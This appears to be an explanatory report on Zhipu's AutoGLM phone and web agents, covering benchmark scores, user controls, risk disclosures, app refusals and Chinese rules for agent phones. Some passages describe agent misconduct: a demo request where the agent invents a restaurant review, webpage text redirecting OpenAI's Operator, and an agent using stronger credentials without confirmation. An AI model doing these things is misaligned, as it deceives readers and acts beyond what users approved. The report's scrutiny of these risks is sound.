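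In a comparison using a smaller model, removing this adjustment lowered the AndroidWorld score from 71.1% to 69.1%. Its clearer benefit was helping the agent finish in fewer steps. Two other parts of the method mattered more to the score. One replays rare successes on difficult tasks, and without it the model scored 63.6%. The other filters out hopeless tasks. If every attempt at a task fails in two consecutive rounds of training, MobileRL draws the task less often for three rounds and then drops it for good. Without this filter, the model scored 64.8%.

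Like AutoGLM's web scores, the 80.2% on AndroidWorld calls for some caution, because Xu and colleagues made their 2,000 practice tasks from AndroidWorld's own templates. They changed the details and starting conditions and removed exact matches with the test. The AndroidLab result is better evidence of how the model handles new situations. The nine-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning used only AndroidWorld tasks, yet its AndroidLab score rose from 45.0% to 53.6%. However, the team chose that training mix after comparing results, which may have raised the score slightly.

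*ComputerRL* (2025) extended the approach to desktop computers. Lai and colleagues let the agent mix clicks with direct commands to programs. They alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on past successes so that the model kept trying varied strategies. Their nine-billion-parameter agent completed 48.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark.

### Where scores stand in 2026

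Several agents now match or pass MobileRL on AndroidWorld. In November 2026, the highest score on the tracker LLM Reference was 85.1%, which the company H measured for its own Holo4-27B model. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for the phone agent it introduces and 80.2% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1. Zhipu's newer general model, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 75.7%, according to LLM Stats, which is lower than the score of the specialist model that Dong's group had trained the year before.

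AndroidLab scores remain lower. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026), in an August 2026 comparison, lists UI-Venus-1.5-8B at 55.1%, less than two points above MobileRL. *PhoneCLI* (2026) reports 47.7% for a later AutoGLM phone model, up from 36.2% for the 2024 system.

On the web, GLM-4-32B has since beaten AutoGLM's 55.2% on WebArena-Lite by using the WebChallenger software, without any fine-tuning. Training has also moved from practice sites to live ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model this way, using screenshots, 412 demonstrations and about 2,200 practice tasks. It completed 67.0% of Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites. The model still learns from its own attempts, and the method still needs a judge. GPT-4.1 filled that role, making about 43,000 judgments per training run at a cost of roughly $545.

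### Real phones and less tidy conditions

Success on AndroidWorld is a poor guide to performance on a real phone. *HyMobileAgent* also includes a test on physical devices, mainly in Chinese apps. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro came first with 44.7%, followed by HyMobileAgent with 42.0%. A nine-billion-parameter AutoGLM model scored 20.7%, and a version of UI-Venus that had scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld scored only 9.7%. The same team built the test and HyMobileAgent, so the test may favour that agent, but this can't explain why UI-Venus did so much worse than on AndroidWorld.

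Scores on real devices aren't always this low. On SPA-Bench, another test that runs on physical phones, *OpenMobile-2* (2026) reports 59.6% for its 27-billion-parameter agent, up from 57.4% before reinforcement learning. Scores also depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In the simulated apps of *MobileGym* (2026), AutoGLM-Phone-9B completed 86.2% of the easiest tasks, but 33.6%, 9.6% and 1.9% at the three harder levels. The easy-task score is close to the 89.7% from 2024, which came from common errands the developers had picked.

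General-purpose models have trouble with longer tasks too. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated copies of real apps, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 had almost the same overall score, about 50%, but scored between 27% and 33% on tasks of 11 or more steps.

Some agents appear to have learned AndroidWorld's particular tasks rather than how to use the apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested agents on AndroidWorld's tasks and on newly written ones in the same text-messaging app. Average success was 80.8% on the old tasks and 62.8% on the new. One agent, UI Voyager-4B, dropped from 94.4% to 25.0%. The new tasks weren't simply harder, since the largest UI-Venus model did slightly better on them. In map apps, however, agents did better on average on the new tasks.

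Phone agents also struggle with interruptions. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, layout changes and ignored taps to AndroidWorld on a simulated phone. Eight open agents, not including AutoGLM, lost 13 to 36 points. Some kept tapping where a button used to be, occasionally dozens of times. Others carried on as though an ignored tap had worked, or followed an advertisement until they ran out of steps. Some closed a pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task.

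The researchers then had one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, check before each action whether the previous one had worked and whether the agent was still on task. This is close to what the AutoWebGLM team had proposed in 2024. Failures fell from 60 to 50 of the 116 tasks with interruptions, and from 44 to 35 without them.

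## AutoGLM in public use, and who oversees its actions

On October 28, 2024, Zhipu opened some of AutoGLM's web features to anyone who installed the Qingyan plugin for Chrome or Edge. Only invited testers could use the phone version, and they had to apply. Liu and colleagues built the phone version as an Android app that operates other apps through AccessibilityService, an Android feature for people who have difficulty using a touchscreen.

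The next release, AutoGLM Rumination, came out in March 2025. Mo and Goh (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI launches free AI agent, intensifying domestic tech race*, describe it as a free agent for web searches, travel planning and research reports. Xu (2025), in *China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants*, reports that AutoGLM 2.0, which could also place orders, make bookings and publish posts, followed on August 20. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, gives the release date as September 10. August 20 is better supported, because Xu was writing the day after the launch and the Index's own entry dates the web and iPhone versions to August.

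AutoGLM 2.0 works on a computer in the cloud. When a website requires a password, the user takes control of that computer and types the password in. This leaves the user's own device free and keeps the agent away from the files on it, but the user has to log in to personal accounts on a machine that Zhipu provides.

On December 8, 2025, Zhipu released Open-AutoGLM, a nine-billion-parameter phone model that anyone can download, along with the software to run it. The software runs on a computer and controls the phone by cable or Wi-Fi through a testing tool for Android developers. According to TechNode, Zhipu said people could keep control of their data by running the model locally or in the cloud. But running it locally requires a powerful graphics card, and the setup guide strongly recommends a hosted service for beginners. Anyone who uses a hosted service sends screenshots of their phone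 to whoever hosts the model.

Zhipu hosts one such model itself. Its undated documentation, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, suggests using it for food orders, hotel reservations, likes and comments.

### Coffee, a restaurant review and the boss's post

The recordings that Liu and colleagues published with the first release include three everyday requests with quite different stakes.

In one recording, the user orders a Luckin Americano with half sugar through the delivery app Meituan. If the agent gets this wrong, the user loses the price of a coffee and will probably notice. In another, the user asks for the best-reviewed hotel near Shanghai Disneyland from November 5 to 10, where a mistake could be more expensive.

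The second request is for a five-star review of a branch of Quanjude, a roast duck restaurant, on the review site Dianping. The request contains no information about a meal, so the agent has to make up whatever it praises. The review could harm diners who rely on it and restaurants that compete with Quanjude. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't protect them, since the user wants the review.

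In the third, the agent likes the latest WeChat post by the user's boss and adds a comment that translates roughly as "very inspiring". The user chose the words but may not have read the post. If the post announced a death in the boss's family, the agent could follow the instruction exactly and still cause serious embarrassment, and deleting the comment would not help once the boss had seen it. Even if the comment suits the post, the boss will probably believe the user read it.

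In AutoGLM's 2024 phone test, an attempt succeeded if it met every requirement in the user's instructions, so an invented review posted under the right restaurant would count as a success.

### What the user can control

AutoWebGLM could already hand a step to the user through its "user_input" command, and Open-AutoGLM has a similar action called "Take_over" for logins and CAPTCHAs. In the guide's sample code, the agent displays a message and waits for the user to do the step and press Enter.

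The software asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. The sample code describes the action, asks the user to type "y" or "n", and treats anything other than "y" as a refusal. A payment clearly counts as sensitive, but it is less clear whether a restaurant review does.

Payments have some extra protection because many apps block screenshots on payment and password pages. The agent then receives a black image, and the software asks the user to take over. This safeguard works only if the app's owner has blocked screenshots, and social media companies have little reason to block them on an ordinary comment page.

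These protections are only defaults in Open-AutoGLM. Whoever runs it can replace the confirmation step with code that always answers yes. Zhipu states in its guide that the project is for research and learning only and forbids illegal uses, but it has no obvious way to enforce these terms when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Zhipu keeps control of the software in the hosted product. In Xu's example, AutoGLM 2.0 fills in an order for 20 bubble teas with a discount coupon and leaves the final payment to the user. Stopping there is sensible because the payment page normally shows the items and the total. Approving a comment is harder if the user sees the comment but not the post it answers.

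Users of the hosted product can also pause or stop the agent at any time, according to the AI Agent Index. This helps only if they are watching, and much of an agent's appeal is that they don't have to. Checking afterwards is also difficult, because the product shows a very abbreviated list of actions and none of the model's reasoning. Open-AutoGLM has the weakest controls but offers a better record, because it can print both the reasoning and the exact action at every step.

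### What Zhipu has published about risk

The Index entry, drawing on checks from December 2025, describes the user as an approver. The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle it can't get past, such as a missing access key. It needs the user for logins, payments and decisions to publish a blog post. Xu reports that AutoGLM 2.0 can publish videos and podcasts directly to social media. Both accounts can be true if the agent publishes after the user approves, but neither explains how much of a video the user has to see before approving it.

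Websites get less information than users do. The Index found that AutoGLM seems to operate pages as a person would, without identifying itself as an agent in its requests. Zhipu says it labels AI-generated content as Chinese rules require. But the Index found nothing about telling other people that they are dealing with an agent, so the boss in the WeChat example might never know that one was involved.

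The Index also found no published safety measures, risk evaluations, outside testing or reward scheme for reporting security flaws. Its search for risk evaluations included the AutoGLM, *MobileRL* and *ComputerRL* papers. It lists government registrations for Zhipu's ChatGLM models, but the model registration number is dated August 2023, more than a year before AutoGLM's release.

"None found" refers only to public documents, so Zhipu may have tested AutoGLM thoroughly without publishing the results. Similarly, the Index's finding of no known incidents doesn't rule them out, since a wrong order or an unwanted comment would rarely make the news. The entry does show that outsiders have little to check.

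Zhipu could have followed the example of OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published seven months before AutoGLM 2.0, which set out the risks of an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI first ran the agent, Operator, without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person, a wrong food delivery order and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

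OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which looks optimistic. If a confirmation can prevent a mistake only when the agent asks for one, confirmations could reduce the risk by at most about 92%, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. Someone approving a medication reminder, for example, could easily miss a wrong date.

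Operator also refused some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. It paused on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user stopped watching. Testers from 20 countries tried to get around its safeguards. Their work and OpenAI's own tests showed that hostile text on a webpage could sometimes redirect the agent, and that safeguards reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

OpenAI's document gives outsiders an error rate to question and a list of the mistakes behind it. The Index found nothing comparable for AutoGLM. Still, OpenAI graded its own product on a small sample of 100 tasks, and publishing such a document doesn't make an agent safe.

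### The case for gradual release

Liu and colleagues argue that agents should be released to users gradually, so that the agent can learn from use how to help people, people have time to adapt, and researchers can discover benefits and risks during development. They also say agents should "augment, not replace, human capabilities".

There are good reasons to start with a small group of invited testers. Practice websites don't involve real people, such as a user's boss, and laboratory tests are unlikely to include every awkward situation that users will run into. Invited testers can find such problems while the harm is still limited. The first release followed this reasoning fairly closely, at least on phones.

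But the argument works only if someone looks for the risks and acts on what they find. The AutoGLM paper appeared within days of the first release, so it could hardly have reported what users experienced. The *MobileRL* and *ComputerRL* papers came out the following year and, according to the Index, contain no risk evaluation either. Zhipu may have learned a lot from its testers, but it is hard to tell whether this influenced its decision to release the product more widely. The December 2025 release also can't be gradual in the same sense, because Zhipu can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

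In its phone test, the team rated each attempt as a success, partial success or failure, with no separate category for attempts that did damage. An agent that got stuck on the menu page and one that ordered 20 coffees to the wrong office could both count as failures, although only the second would cost the user money. Liu and colleagues add that unfinished tasks still help because the agent has done half the work. That is true of a half-filled shopping cart, but less so of a trip for which the agent has booked a non-refundable hotel and no train ticket.

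The "augment, not replace" principle fits some parts of AutoGLM better than others. AutoGLM leaves payment to the user, so the user still makes the most important decision. But when asked for a review, the agent supplies an opinion that should have come from a diner. Xu reports that by the launch of AutoGLM 2.0, Zhipu was promoting an agent that "can do your work for you", which is closer to replacing the user's effort than to augmenting it.

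Training may also discourage the agent from asking questions. *WebRL* and *MobileRL* reward completed tasks, and neither has a stated reward for asking at the right moment. *MobileRL* also penalizes extra steps. If the shortest success takes six steps, adding a seventh to ask permission would cut the reward from 1 to about 0.86. This possible effect on asking is inferred from the formulas, and nobody has shown that AutoGLM asks too rarely as a result. Zhipu may teach the agent to ask through other training, or have the surrounding software force it to.

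Dong was one of 30 authors on the paper that argued for gradual release. That argument can fairly be called the group's position, but it doesn't show his view of any particular safeguard. Zhipu's later marketing represents the company's position.

### Apps that refuse

App owners had no say in AutoGLM's early releases. The clearest evidence of how they feel about phone agents comes from Doubao Phone Assistant, a product of TikTok's owner ByteDance that is built into phones made by Nubia. It can read the screen and tap much as AutoGLM does.

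ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao Phone Assistant in December 2025. Users soon reported login problems, CAPTCHAs and crashes in WeChat, Taobao and other apps, according to GeekPark's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026). WeChat's representative denied taking any specific action and suggested that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026). ByteDance then restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, competitive games and apps that pay users for activity.

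The consumer version, launched in September 2026, came with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. App developers can use it to allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a single page or a particular kind of action. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only in apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance began treating a developer's silence as permission and opening the remaining apps to the assistant in order of risk.

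By GeekPark's count, 155 apps had refused by the end of the 30 days. They included WeChat, Taobao, the payment app Alipay, Meituan, several banks, and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (Lü, 2026) also lists Xiaohongshu. At least four of the seven apps in AutoGLM's 2024 phone test have therefore refused Doubao, so it can't order the coffee on Meituan or comment on the boss's WeChat post for its users.

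In *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, Hsiao (2026) concludes that models can now operate a smartphone and that the remaining question is whether apps will let them. Hsiao is right that app permission is a question but overstates what models can do, since the best agent in *HyMobileAgent*'s test on physical phones completed fewer than half the tasks.

The published list gives no reasons for the refusals. Lü suggests privacy for messaging apps, disputed payments for shops, identity checks for banks and cheating for games. CCTV News's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) adds that nobody has settled who is responsible if an authorised agent is compromised or leaks private information. These concerns are real, but app owners also have money at stake. Huxiu's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) points out that an agent going straight to the order page skips the advertisements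 and recommendations a person would see. So the refusals are not good evidence that Doubao is unsafe.

Users and app owners may also disagree about who should decide whether an agent can use an app. A user can let a friend order lunch on their phone without asking Meituan, and may see no reason why an agent should be different. An app owner can reply that one friend is easy to accommodate, but software that operates millions of accounts could flood the app with fake reviews or automated purchases. CCTV News compares ByteDance's rules to the robots protocol, which website owners use to specify the pages search engines may collect. The protocol began as a proposal and became a widely accepted standard.

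A refusal of this kind works only if the agent's maker respects it or the app can detect the agent. ByteDance has promised to respect refusals. Open-AutoGLM can also exclude particular apps, but the person running it makes that choice by editing its instructions. Its list of supported apps includes WeChat, Taobao and Meituan. AutoGLM doesn't appear to identify itself, so a developer who wanted to keep it out of an app would have to detect it from its behaviour, and could block some human users by mistake.

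Another Chinese phone, the STEPX Neo, avoids the problem by using only the functions that app companies choose to open to it. Huxiu reports that nearly 100 companies have agreed to take part, including Alipay and Meituan. The drawback is that each company decides what the agent can do in its app. Meituan opened its errand service but not food delivery, so the agent can send a courier but can't order coffee from Meituan's delivery menu.

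### Rules for agent phones

Chinese authorities have allowed these phones on the market while adding requirements. The Nubia phone with Doubao got network approval in late August 2026, and the STEPX Neo and three Honor phones followed in September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

In June 2026, China introduced a national standard that gives agents digital IDs, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. In July, 31 internet companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pact on how agents handle personal data, described in TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

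The industry ministry went further on November 6 with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. Before a device can go on sale, its manufacturer must test that the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that agents used on these devices should also carry a unique identity code. Major changes to a device require a report to the ministry and further testing. Zhou's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), adds that the ministry wants app developers to declare whether they accept agents, which would make something like ByteDance's arrangement general practice.

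On the same day, the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research institute, published a list of ten risks from agents. One is that an agent might look for more powerful login credentials and use them without the user's confirmation, leaving no record of approval. People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) cites the warning as background to the ministry's notice.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AutoGLM. The device tests cover agents that come with a phone, so they would apply if a manufacturer built AutoGLM into one. AutoGLM 2.0 runs on a cloud computer, and Open-AutoGLM can control an ordinary phone from a laptop. Neither has to be on the phone when the phone goes on sale, which is when the ministry's tests take place.
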